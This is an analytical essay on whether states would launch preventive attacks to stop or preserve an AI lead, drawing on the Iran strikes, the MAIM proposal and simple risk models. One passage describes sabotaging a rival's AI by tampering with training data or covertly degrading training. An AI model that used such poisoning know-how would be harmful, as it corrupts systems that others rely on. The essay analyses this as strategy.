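On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined in. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating, according to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. This stockpile was enough for ten bombs if enriched further. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, had no credible indication that Iran was running a coordinated weapons programme. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* concludes from the pace of the strikes and the choice of targets that no imminent threat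 of a bomb drove the decision to attack, which makes the strikes preventive.

President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme, but his own government's estimates were more modest. A leaked early assessment by military intelligence put the setback at only months, though CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* describes it as a low-confidence judgement. The Pentagon later estimated a setback of up to two years. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026) reports a third assessment, in which American agencies estimated that Iran would have needed three to six months to build a bomb before the strikes and about nine months to a year after them. On those figures, the strikes added three to nine months to the time Iran would need once it decided to build a bomb, which gave more warning but did not rule out a weapon.

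The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Trump named preventing an Iranian bomb as one of the main aims (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny*). After two months of fighting, the American estimate had not changed. Most of the strikes had hit conventional forces, government institutions and industry, although Israel had bombed several nuclear facilities.

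The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research organisation, judged the attacks more successful. It found that they had ruined important facilities and killed people central to the weapons effort, according to *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026). Even if this is right, the estimated delay might not be much longer, because Iran may still have its enriched uranium, which is among the hardest parts of a bomb to produce.

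Diplomacy has not settled the matter either. In June 2026, the United States and Iran reached a preliminary agreement that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). By July American forces were striking Iran again, and in October Vice President Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity. In November Iran's security chief said that none of the enriched material would leave the country, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country* (2026).

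The attacks also made the programme harder to monitor. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November in which the agency said it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, so the attackers now have less reliable information about the uranium that matters most.

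### What the cases have in common

The table lists the main cases in which a nuclear-armed state saw a rival gaining on it.

| Period | State losing its advantage | Rival | Could the rival retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | United States | Soviet Union | No | No attack |
| 1950–54 | United States | Soviet Union | Yes, to a limited extent | Build-up, no attack |
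| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Yes | Blockade, then a deal |
| 1963–70 | United States | Soviet Union | Yes | No attack |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | No | Air strike |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Possibly, with one or two bombs | Strike planned, then a deal |
| 2003 | United States | Iraq | No | Invasion |
| 2025–26 | Israel and United States | Iran | No | Air strikes, then war |

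None of these states bombed or invaded the home territory of a rival that definitely had nuclear weapons. Those that attacked were stronger than their targets and wanted to keep a weapon out of a rival's hands. They resemble a leader protecting an AI monopoly more than a laggard trying to prevent one, which gives some support to Burdette and Demelash's ranking. The support is weak because a state that is behind in nuclear technology usually also lacks the strength to attack. Iran, for example, could not have bombed American laboratories. China has missiles, cyber forces and a nuclear arsenal, so it would have options that earlier laggards lacked.

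The absence of attacks on nuclear-armed rivals could also have several causes. Nuclear deterrence is the obvious one, but the United States also held back from 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union had no bomb. Soviet conventional strength, moral objections and confidence in America's economy all discouraged an attack, and eight cases are far too few to separate the effects of these causes. All eight responses were American or Israeli, so a habit of either country's policy could look like a general rule.

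Nuclear weapons do not rule out every kind of attack. In May 2025 Indian aircraft and missiles struck targets deep inside Pakistan, and the conflict escalated quickly, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. India was responding to a terrorist attack in Kashmir, not trying to stop a power shift. But the fighting shows that a government may bomb a nuclear-armed neighbour if it expects both sides to keep the conflict limited, and an attack on a few AI facilities could begin with the same expectation.

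AI programmes are also harder to monitor than bomb programmes. A nuclear test is unmistakable, and inspectors can detect traces of uranium, measure stocks and count centrifuges. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a strategically decisive system or answering customers' questions. A government might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat.

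A country can do without its own enrichment plant much more easily than a modern economy could suddenly do without AI. Private companies build most advanced AI and sell it to businesses and the public, so bombing their data centres would immediately harm the wider economy, not just military projects. That should make the victim's response harsher. An attack could also push commercial laboratories into a secret state programme, as the Osirak raid apparently did with Iraq's scientists.

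Iran's surviving uranium is a problem for the attackers because it is small enough to move and hide. Copies of an AI model would be even easier to hide. Chips and power stations are harder to replace, so an attacker might still delay further training or large-scale use for some time by destroying them.

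## Whether the state that is behind would strike first

China can attack the leading state's technology at its source, which Iraq and Iran could not do. In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that a great power in this position would do so. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. In their account, the great powers watch one another's AI projects and sabotage any that seems about to give its owner dominance. The sabotage might start with cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. They hope the threat will keep the peace, because a government that expects sabotage has less reason to race.

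Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival had harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call such action preemption, but the usual term would be prevention.

The prediction depends on a chain of beliefs. Before attacking, Chinese leaders would have to conclude that:

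- AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage;
- the United States will use that advantage against China;
- the breakthrough is coming, and there is still time to act;
- force can stop it, or delay it for long enough to matter;
- a risk of nuclear war is better than submission.

In a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney condensed the argument into three claims and estimated the odds of each. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose either its ruling party or its place as a great power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all the claims hold.

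The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance of attacks that cause this much delay, but only a 17 per cent chance that China makes them and the United States refuses to back down, even though Delaney finds the logic of sabotage strong. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and they are of little use for estimating nuclear risk because Delaney thinks cyberattacks are much more likely than missile strikes.

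### Would AI put China at America's mercy?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out two conditions for a decisive military advantage. AI would have to improve military power in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. It would also have to stop other nuclear powers from credibly threatening retaliation. Katzke and Futerman take both conditions from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, without arguing that either will hold. They reply that if these people are right, China has good reason to attack. This argument is effective against advocates of a race, but it is not evidence that AI will be decisive.

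Expert guesses differ widely on whether a country that alone had superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks it more likely than not. A reader who had looked into the same question put the chance below 10 per cent, mainly because it is so hard to reliably destroy a rival's ability to retaliate.

Fearon makes the most detailed case for the sceptics in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. His example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not made it give them up despite an enormous advantage in wealth and weapons. If the United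 States cannot subdue North Korea with a lead this large, Fearon sees no reason why faster economic growth from AGI would let it subdue China.

AGI would change this only if it allowed a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to work together. Disabling the enemy's communications would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon also draws on the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to track every hidden weapon may be beyond any computer.

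The defender, meanwhile, can keep developing countermeasures. If AGI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, China could move its missile submarines to Qinghai Lake, where American submarine hunters could not follow. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part to get around American missile defences. A desperate state could hide nuclear devices in its rival's territory in advance. Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields, which shows that a country at war can fail to notice such preparations.

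A sudden breakthrough might not leave enough time for these countermeasures, but the United States would also need time to exploit it. Mueller assumes that armed forces and economies would need more than a few years to integrate AGI after it arrived, because people would still have to build the weapons and learn to use them.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle in advance whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, because people who speculate about it might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it isn't evidence that disarmament is possible. For any AI that analysts can now describe, Fearon's conclusion is better supported than the possibility of disarmament. He concludes that a nuclear power would lose influence if it fell behind but could still protect its territory and government.

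### Would China expect the United States to use its advantage?

Because of the commitment problem, Chinese leaders would fear American dominance even without proof of hostile intentions, and some American statements would add to their fears. Katzke and Futerman cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and that this might bring an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so a Communist government could easily read the phrase as a threat. Delaney adds that the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments that challenged its core interests.

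He also gives a reason why a dominant United States might leave China alone. Even a confrontation it was sure to win would divert resources from a booming economy, end profitable trade, and expose American cities to any surviving Chinese warheads. Chinese leaders might find this plausible, but they would be relying on a future American government to reason the same way. If they already believed that the United States would be able to disarm them, uncertainty about whether it intended to would probably not reassure them much.

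### Would Chinese leaders recognise the breakthrough in time?

A nuclear attack is an obvious event, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States could move towards superintelligence in steps so small that none would seem worth starting a war over.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that one step would stand out, which they call an "intelligence recursion". AI systems would carry out AI research entirely on their own and design their successors, which could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, giving rivals time to disrupt it. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, thinks it might take only days or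 weeks. He also doubts that states could monitor the thresholds meant to trigger sabotage.

Delaney argues that China would have both the motive and the opportunity to attack only if an American breakthrough took months to years. China might not notice a much faster one in time, and a much slower one might give the United States no decisive advantage to fear. Even at the speed in between, China's spies would have to learn what an American company was doing with models it had not released. Many influential people in China also doubt that large language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might dismiss accurate intelligence until it was too late.

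Poor information could make a Chinese attack more likely instead of encouraging restraint. Jason Ross Arnold warns in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states might struggle to observe a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they blame the race itself rather than their proposal, which is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy.

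### Could force stop it?

American AI has some obvious weak points. The largest data centres use so much power and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks on these weak points would achieve enough. A cyberattack might not stop a project completely, and companies might learn to spread training across many sites, leaving no single target worth hitting. Mueller notes that the American AI industry is large and varied, so a few low-casualty strikes would not cripple it.

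But China might not need to cripple the US AI industry. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind. If the gap is still about that size, six months of disruption could bring the two countries level. Retaliation might then cancel the gain, because China has fewer advanced chips and would find it harder to replace any that it lost. It is less clear whether the United States could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate against China's AI industry. In a footnote, Mueller suggests that a state losing the race might happily sacrifice its own AI assets to destroy its opponent's more valuable ones.

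Threatening sabotage might not work either. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the original MAIM proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, one of their objections was that a state would lose about as much by halting its own programme as by having it sabotaged. The United States might as well carry on and hope that any attack failed. China would then have to carry out its threat, which is much more dangerous than making it.

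Geography makes the problem worse for China. Delaney lists the possible attacks in order of severity:

- cyberattacks on data centres and training;
- sabotage by hired criminals, such as cutting cables or damaging grid connections;
- frequent assassinations of leading researchers;
- conventional missile strikes;
- small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure;
- nuclear explosions high above the United States, to destroy electronics over a wide area.

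China could attempt the first three without using its armed forces openly. Conventional missile strikes would be harder, because its known intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads. Even if China fitted some with conventional warheads, American officers watching a launch could not be sure which kind a missile carried. Delaney thinks high-altitude explosions could set American AI back by years, but the United States would almost certainly treat them as a nuclear attack. China therefore has few options between covert sabotage, which might fail, and acts that Washington could mistake for the start of a nuclear war.

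### Copying instead of attacking

Stealing the technology would be much safer than attacking it. A trained AI model is a set of files, and Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very probably steal one if it wanted to. The Soviet Union did this when it was behind in nuclear technology. Its spies obtained important secrets from the American bomb project, and it built its own bomb without attacking the United States.

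Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a fast follower, and adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI developed by a private company. An American breakthrough would look less threatening if the government had to negotiate with a company before using it. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, likewise find that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

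However, a follower needs to be able to catch up, and China might not be able to. Delaney points out that even with the same models, China would have fewer chips to run them on. If AI were doing most of the research, the country with more chips would have more AI researchers, so a model China stole would immediately start falling behind.

Better American security could also close off this route. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the United States: if China can steal American research, the United States gains little by racing, and if it cannot, China has more reason to attack. They add that putting a project in one well-guarded place would make it easier to destroy in a single strike. The lagging state's restraint today may therefore depend on security weaknesses that the leader is trying to fix.

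The argument for copying is weaker for Russia, which has a nuclear arsenal about as large as America's but only a weak AI industry, and could not do much with a stolen model. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states like Russia might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing the best models. Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason than China to attack. Most writing on the AI race treats it as a contest between the United States and China, so analysts may overlook Russia, the lagging state with the fewest alternatives to attacking.

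### Would China prefer a risk of nuclear war?

An all-out nuclear war would be at least as bad for China as American domination, so the argument for attacking depends on the conflict staying limited. Katzke and Futerman reason that because both governments would want to avoid nuclear war, China might expect the United States to respond cautiously to a limited attack. If China could remove the American lead this way, it might prefer the remaining risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. They add that conventional and cyber weapons could make an attack more likely, because they would seem less likely to provoke all-out retaliation.

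As evidence, they cite a war game about a race to build AI powerful enough to transform the world, in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This shows that people who accept the logic of the race can persuade themselves to attack. But the players knew from the rules that the technology was real and powerful, whereas actual leaders would have to judge that for themselves. The players' mistakes also put no real cities at risk.

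American policy gives China reason to expect a harsher response. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Chinese leaders could easily see the choice that way, because an attack would create a danger of war immediately, while American domination would still be only a prediction.

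Rendall and colleagues compare a state that fears a rival's decisive advantage to the United States during the Cuban Missile Crisis. They think either superpower would be especially likely to risk escalation if the other's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of self-improvement. The comparison is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence about how the state that is behind would act, because the weaker side in 1962, the Soviet Union, backed down. Kennedy also had photographs of the missile sites, whereas a Chinese leader would probably have to act on intelligence reports about software.

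Japan in 1941 is a closer parallel, and Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race would feel similar desperation. But Japan did not have to fear nuclear retaliation, and it had no nuclear weapons to fall back on. Its leaders also thought that the American oil embargo would soon leave their navy unable to fight, whereas China's nuclear forces would still be usable on the day an American company developed AGI.

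### What matters is what leaders believe

Fearon shows that a Chinese attack would probably be a mistake, but not that China would avoid making it. Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces.

How strongly leaders believe they will end up at America's mercy also matters. Suppose, on the earlier scale for critical risk, that an attack has a 30 per cent chance of success and other losses of 8. Leaders who saw a one in ten chance of that outcome would not attack at all. At even odds, they would accept a nuclear risk of about 14 per cent, and if they were certain, 57 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that leaders can be far from certain and still accept a serious risk.

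At present, scepticism about how powerful AI will become probably makes an attack less likely. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments see training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Leaders would need to be very confident in a theory about future technology to reverse that judgement. A reader of Delaney's essay on war suggested that even superintelligence might look to the world mostly like a useful commercial product, with its military uses growing too gradually to cause alarm.

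Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it is the job of intelligence agencies to worry about such threats. They say that many American analysts already understand the strategic importance of AI, and they see no reason to assume that Chinese analysts are less alert. They add that attitudes can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are probably right about the analysts, who need little persuading to spy on a rival or prepare a cyberattack. But political leaders decide whether to approve an attack that might start a nuclear war, and approving one requires much more confidence than preparing one.

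Some of that confidence may come from American politicians and companies. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported President Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Rendall and colleagues quote as an example of the growing belief that the two countries are in a race. Chinese leaders might dismiss this as salesmanship, or they might conclude that the American government expects AI to be decisive and intends to use it that way.

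Even leaders who believed their nuclear forces were in danger could respond without attacking anyone. They could build more missiles, as China is already doing, move them more often, or hide more submarines. An attack on American laboratories would become tempting only if they expected the danger to arrive before these measures could work.

### Taiwan

Chinese leaders who wanted to slow American AI might cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan instead of attacking the United States. This would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, because Washington already restricts the sale of the best chips to China.

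A blockade would work slowly, however. It would stop deliveries of new chips but leave existing data centres running, and factories in the United States now make some advanced chips too. It could slow a race lasting years but would do little against a project months from success. A laggard that feared an imminent breakthrough would still have to consider attacking the project itself.

Taiwan gives China a separate reason to act early. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to protect a country's homeland even if the country falls far behind, but he does not expect them to protect every territory its leaders want. He thinks AI could help a state seize or defend smaller territories that matter for nationalist reasons, and he lists Taiwan among the issues that could lead nuclear powers into dangerous brinkmanship. A modest American lead in AI-guided weapons might make an invasion of Taiwan hopeless.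 If Chinese leaders expected this, they might invade while they still had a chance of success, even if they thought the mainland was safe.

For China, a blockade would carry less nuclear risk than a strike on American soil. It need not kill any Americans at first, and China could lift it at any time, as Stalin lifted his blockade of Berlin. But China would also be more likely to try a blockade because it looks safer, so a blockade could add more to the overall risk of nuclear use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blockade has a 40 per cent chance of leading to fighting, and that such fighting has a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use. The nuclear risk of a blockade is then 2 per cent. If a missile strike on American data centres has a 90 per cent chance of leading to fighting, and that fighting has a 20 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, the nuclear risk of a strike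 is 18 per cent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that China chooses the blockade and a 1 per cent chance that it chooses the strike, the blockade adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall risk and the strike adds 0.18.

War over Taiwan could also remove the restraints on attacking American AI directly. Delaney thinks strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting. Chinese leaders who would never have started a war over data centres might then target them. American leaders would face a similar temptation.

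### When the laggard would be the greater danger

The argument depends most on the belief that AI will take away China's ability to retaliate. Chinese leaders who believe this may find even a high risk of war acceptable, and doubts about American intentions would do little to reassure them. Otherwise, China can tolerate being behind, and copying is clearly better than attacking. Delaney's 60 per cent estimate for Chinese attacks applies only if Chinese leaders have already reached a conclusion of this kind. If they haven't, the chance of an attack meant to stop American AI should be close to zero.

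The belief that force would work matters nearly as much. Leaders could be terrified of American AI and still hold back if they thought sabotage would gain them only a few weeks. Before striking, they would also have to believe the breakthrough was months away, since with more time they could protect their nuclear forces, and with less they could not plan an attack.

A state that was behind, held all these beliefs and had given up hope of copying the leader would be more dangerous than a leader that only wanted to keep its advantage. It would have less to lose, and waiting would make its position worse. China does not fit this description in late 2026, because it is only months behind and has a growing nuclear arsenal. It would come closer if it lost access to both advanced chips and American research just as its intelligence services reported that American AI was improving itself. Russia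 has less hope of catching up, so it might take less to persuade it to strike. For China, a crisis over Taiwan is more likely to lead to nuclear escalation, because it could begin even if China held none of these beliefs about superintelligence.

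## Whether the state that is ahead would strike to keep its lead

A state that already had AGI might attack from a position of strength to keep its rival from developing it too. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack* and the working paper before it, both by Burdette and Demelash, rate this path to preventive war as unlikely, but more likely than an attack to stop a rival from gaining an AGI monopoly.

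Some advocates of racing expect the winner to use force to keep its lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which a state with a decisive strategic advantage forcibly stops all other AI programmes and so makes its position permanent. The paper adds that the winner might not remain stable at home.

### The four variables

Burdette and Demelash took rapid progress towards AGI as given and asked what it would mean for peace. They set out four variables that affect the pressure for preventive action, then worked through three scenarios for how that pressure might lead to war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the variables from the later version:

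- the characteristics of the power shift that leaders expect;
- how effective the different preventive strategies would be;
- what those strategies would cost;
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

The study found that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is even greater if they also expect rapid change and lasting benefits from getting AGI first. Clark explains that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

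Clark takes this to mean that a state is more likely to attack if it is in the lead. But the passage he quotes is about a belief that leaders on either side could hold. According to another passage, leaders might gamble on force if they expected AGI to put them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and thought they could avoid a general war. That applies at least as well to a desperate state that is behind as to one that is ahead.

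The four variables still suggest why a leader might be more likely to attack. The table applies them to the United States as the leader and China as the laggard.

| Variable | China, trying to prevent a monopoly | United States, trying to preserve one |
|---|---|---|
| Expected power shift | Possibly ruinous, but uncertain until it happens | Probably smaller, but easier to foresee |
| Effectiveness of force | Large, varied target that is hard to reach | Smaller industry, within reach of American forces |
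| Cost of force | Retaliation by a state with stronger forces and perhaps AGI | Retaliation by a weaker state that still has nuclear weapons |
| Inevitability of conflict | Depends on how it expects Washington to use AGI | Depends on how it expects Beijing to use AGI |

On this reading, China would have the stronger motive and the United States the better opportunity. The leader would be more dangerous only if opportunity mattered more than motive. Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that it does, since strong states carried them out against weaker ones. But scenarios can show only how a war might start, not how often one would.

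The ranking also does not show how often each situation will arise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance of an AGI monopoly lasting long enough for its owner to consider an attack, and a 10 per cent chance that the owner would then attack. The overall chance of such an attack is 1 per cent. Suppose also that there is a 40 per cent chance that a laggard sees a monopoly coming, and a 4 per cent chance that it would then attack. The overall chance of that attack is 1.6 per cent. In this example, the laggard accounts for most of the risk even though the leader is more than twice as likely to attack when it has the chance.

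### What could make a leader bolder

A government that had AGI would know from experience what the system could do. Its officials might have watched it design a weapon or break into a protected network. If the United States got AGI first, its officials would therefore be unlikely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as governments do now, even if officials in Beijing still did.

Experience with AGI could also make the leading state less worried about losing its lead. CNAS argues that AGI might add to a country's power in several ways, including new military capabilities and faster growth, but that each has limits. A government that had tried to exploit AGI and been disappointed would see less reason to fight for a monopoly.

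A little evidence suggests that believing in the value of being first makes officials bolder. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. However, these were recommendations made in an exercise, and an aggressive response need not involve force.

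#### Limiting retaliation

The leading state may hope that its AI can protect it from the consequences of attacking. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that to have a decisive strategic advantage, that state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation until it was no longer unacceptably disastrous. The rival could meanwhile take countermeasures, such as the "doomsday" weapons and attacks on the AI that *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers. Fearon's objection that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike also applies here. An AGI might tell American leaders that the plan would work, but they would have no safe way to check.

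The leading state may become bolder even if it cannot disarm its rival, as long as it believes the rival would not answer a conventional attack on data centres with nuclear weapons. American leaders could persuade themselves that China would accept the loss because a nuclear response would lead to its own destruction. This belief is more dangerous than the belief that a first strike could destroy all of China's nuclear weapons, because it is easier to hold.

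#### Stopping the rival's programme

China would find it harder than the United States to replace lost chips, so an attack could delay its AI industry for longer. The United States would also have more ways to attack. The expert version of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how insiders could tamper with a rival's training data or chip factories, and how hackers could quietly degrade training so that the finished AI performs poorly. It compares this with Stuxnet, a computer program that secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges. Stuxnet is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, so it is a precedent for sabotage by the side that is ahead.

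Sabotage of this kind might delay a single project, but stopping a whole industry would be much harder. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

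Mazarr criticised the idea that states would deter each other by threatening sabotage, but his argument applies equally to a leader with a monopoly. The argument is strong for today's conventional forces, but it would be weaker if AGI made cyberattacks far more effective, or if China had concentrated its most advanced work in a few places. In either case, the attack would be easiest for the United States exactly when it was most worried about losing its lead.

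### How a lead erodes

The leading state has a motive to strike preventively only if it expects its rival to catch up. Some researchers think that would happen quickly. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A rival can also catch up without espionage.

#### Distillation

Distillation means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The method is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

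American companies, including OpenAI, have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this has helped, because the Chinese developers also do strong research of their own.

Developers can distil a model only if they can query it, so the United States could prevent distillation of an AGI by keeping it secret and releasing only weaker systems to the public. But companies would then lose the revenue they earn, and the chance to learn from mistakes, when customers use their best models.

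#### Theft

A thief who copied an AI model's files would get the whole model instead of an imitation. The owner would still have the original and might not notice. As Wildeford and Delaney argued, China could probably steal an American model if it tried. American analysts think theft can work, since CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first.

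A stolen model still needs chips to run, so the leading state can limit the damage from a theft by restricting the chip supply. But the leading state cannot take back the knowledge of how the model works.

#### Chips abroad

Despite American restrictions on chip sales, Chinese companies have rented time on advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Renting is harder to police than buying because the chips never enter China. The leading state could try to prevent this by controlling who uses the chips as well as who buys them, but Chinese developers might then learn to do more with fewer chips.

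#### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and modify it. American open-weight models could in principle help China catch up. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.

Such releases give China little at present, because Chinese companies publish strong open models of their own. Open weights now reduce the American lead mainly by spreading capable AI to other countries, and an attack on China could not undo that spread.

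China could also overtake the United States in the military use of AI even if its technology still trailed. The Cipher Brief argues that China can put its technology companies to work for its armed forces almost at once, whereas Washington first has to pass legislation. An American government that accepted this argument would worry about losing its military advantage even if American models stayed ahead.

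### When a lead lasts

An early lead might also grow on its own. Sytsma (2026) models two competing economies in *Decisive Economic Advantage* to find out when this would happen. He uses "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself until nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance. The term refers to a capacity for dominance, whether or not the leader intends to use it.

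The model tracks the gap between the two economies in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware. The follower counters these effects by copying and investing.

A simplified version leaves out hardware and capital. Let T be the technology gap and D the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each economy uses AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying closes 20 per cent of the technology gap each year and that 10 per cent of the deployment gap closes by itself. Then

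yearly change in T = −0.2T + βD

yearly change in D = ρT − 0.1D

where β (beta) measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ (rho) measures how much better technology widens use. The gaps eventually shrink if β × ρ is less than 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, and they grow if it is more. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.2, the product is 0.04, and the lead eventually grows by about 6 per cent a year even though copying never stops.

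A lead can therefore become permanent without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma calls this the accumulation-driven pathway. An intelligence explosion, by contrast, could increase the technology gap regardless of how widely either country uses AI.

The same equations show why a technological leader might worry about deployment. If β and ρ are both 0.2, a country that starts one unit ahead in technology and one unit behind in deployment will eventually fall behind in both. The American lead in models would be less safe than it looks if China were much better at using AI.

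Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, copying and slow investment gradually erased the lead, while in others even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. The simulations show that both outcomes are possible under many assumptions, but not which is more likely in reality. The main model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, and it leaves out misuse and loss of control. A hundredfold income gap, which Sytsma uses to mark the most severe cases, would not by itself remove China's nuclear weapons.

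#### What durability does to the motive

A leading state would have no need to attack if it expected its lead to grow on its own, and an attack would gain it only a little time if it expected to lose the lead whatever it did. The temptation to attack is greatest when the state thinks that stopping one rival now could let it keep a monopoly permanently. A leading state could therefore expect lasting benefits from being first, as the RAND study describes, and still feel a need to use force.

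In the earlier example of a leader protecting a monopoly, a monopoly is worth 100, parity 80 and nuclear war 0, and the attack has an even chance of success. The leader gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the one before. If a successful attack preserves the monopoly for n years, the outcome is worth 80 + 20(1 − 0.9ⁿ). For five years this is 88.2, so an attack with an even chance of success is worth 84.1, and the critical risk is 1 − 80/84.1, or about 5 per cent.

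| How much longer the monopoly would last | Critical risk with no other costs | Critical risk with other costs of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | Does not attack |
| Five years | 5% | Does not attack |
| Ten years | 8% | Does not attack |
| Permanently | 11% | 2% |

Because American and Chinese models now follow one another so quickly, a strike would more realistically extend the leader's advantage by a year than make it permanent. The numbers are invented, but they show that a leader has little reason to risk nuclear war to delay its rival.

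### What the leader could do instead

Export controls are a much safer way to preserve a lead than an attack. In the simplified model with β and ρ at 0.1, the follower catches up because copying closes 20 per cent of the technology gap each year. If tighter controls and better security cut that to 5 per cent, the threshold falls from 0.02 to 0.005, and the lead grows without an attack.

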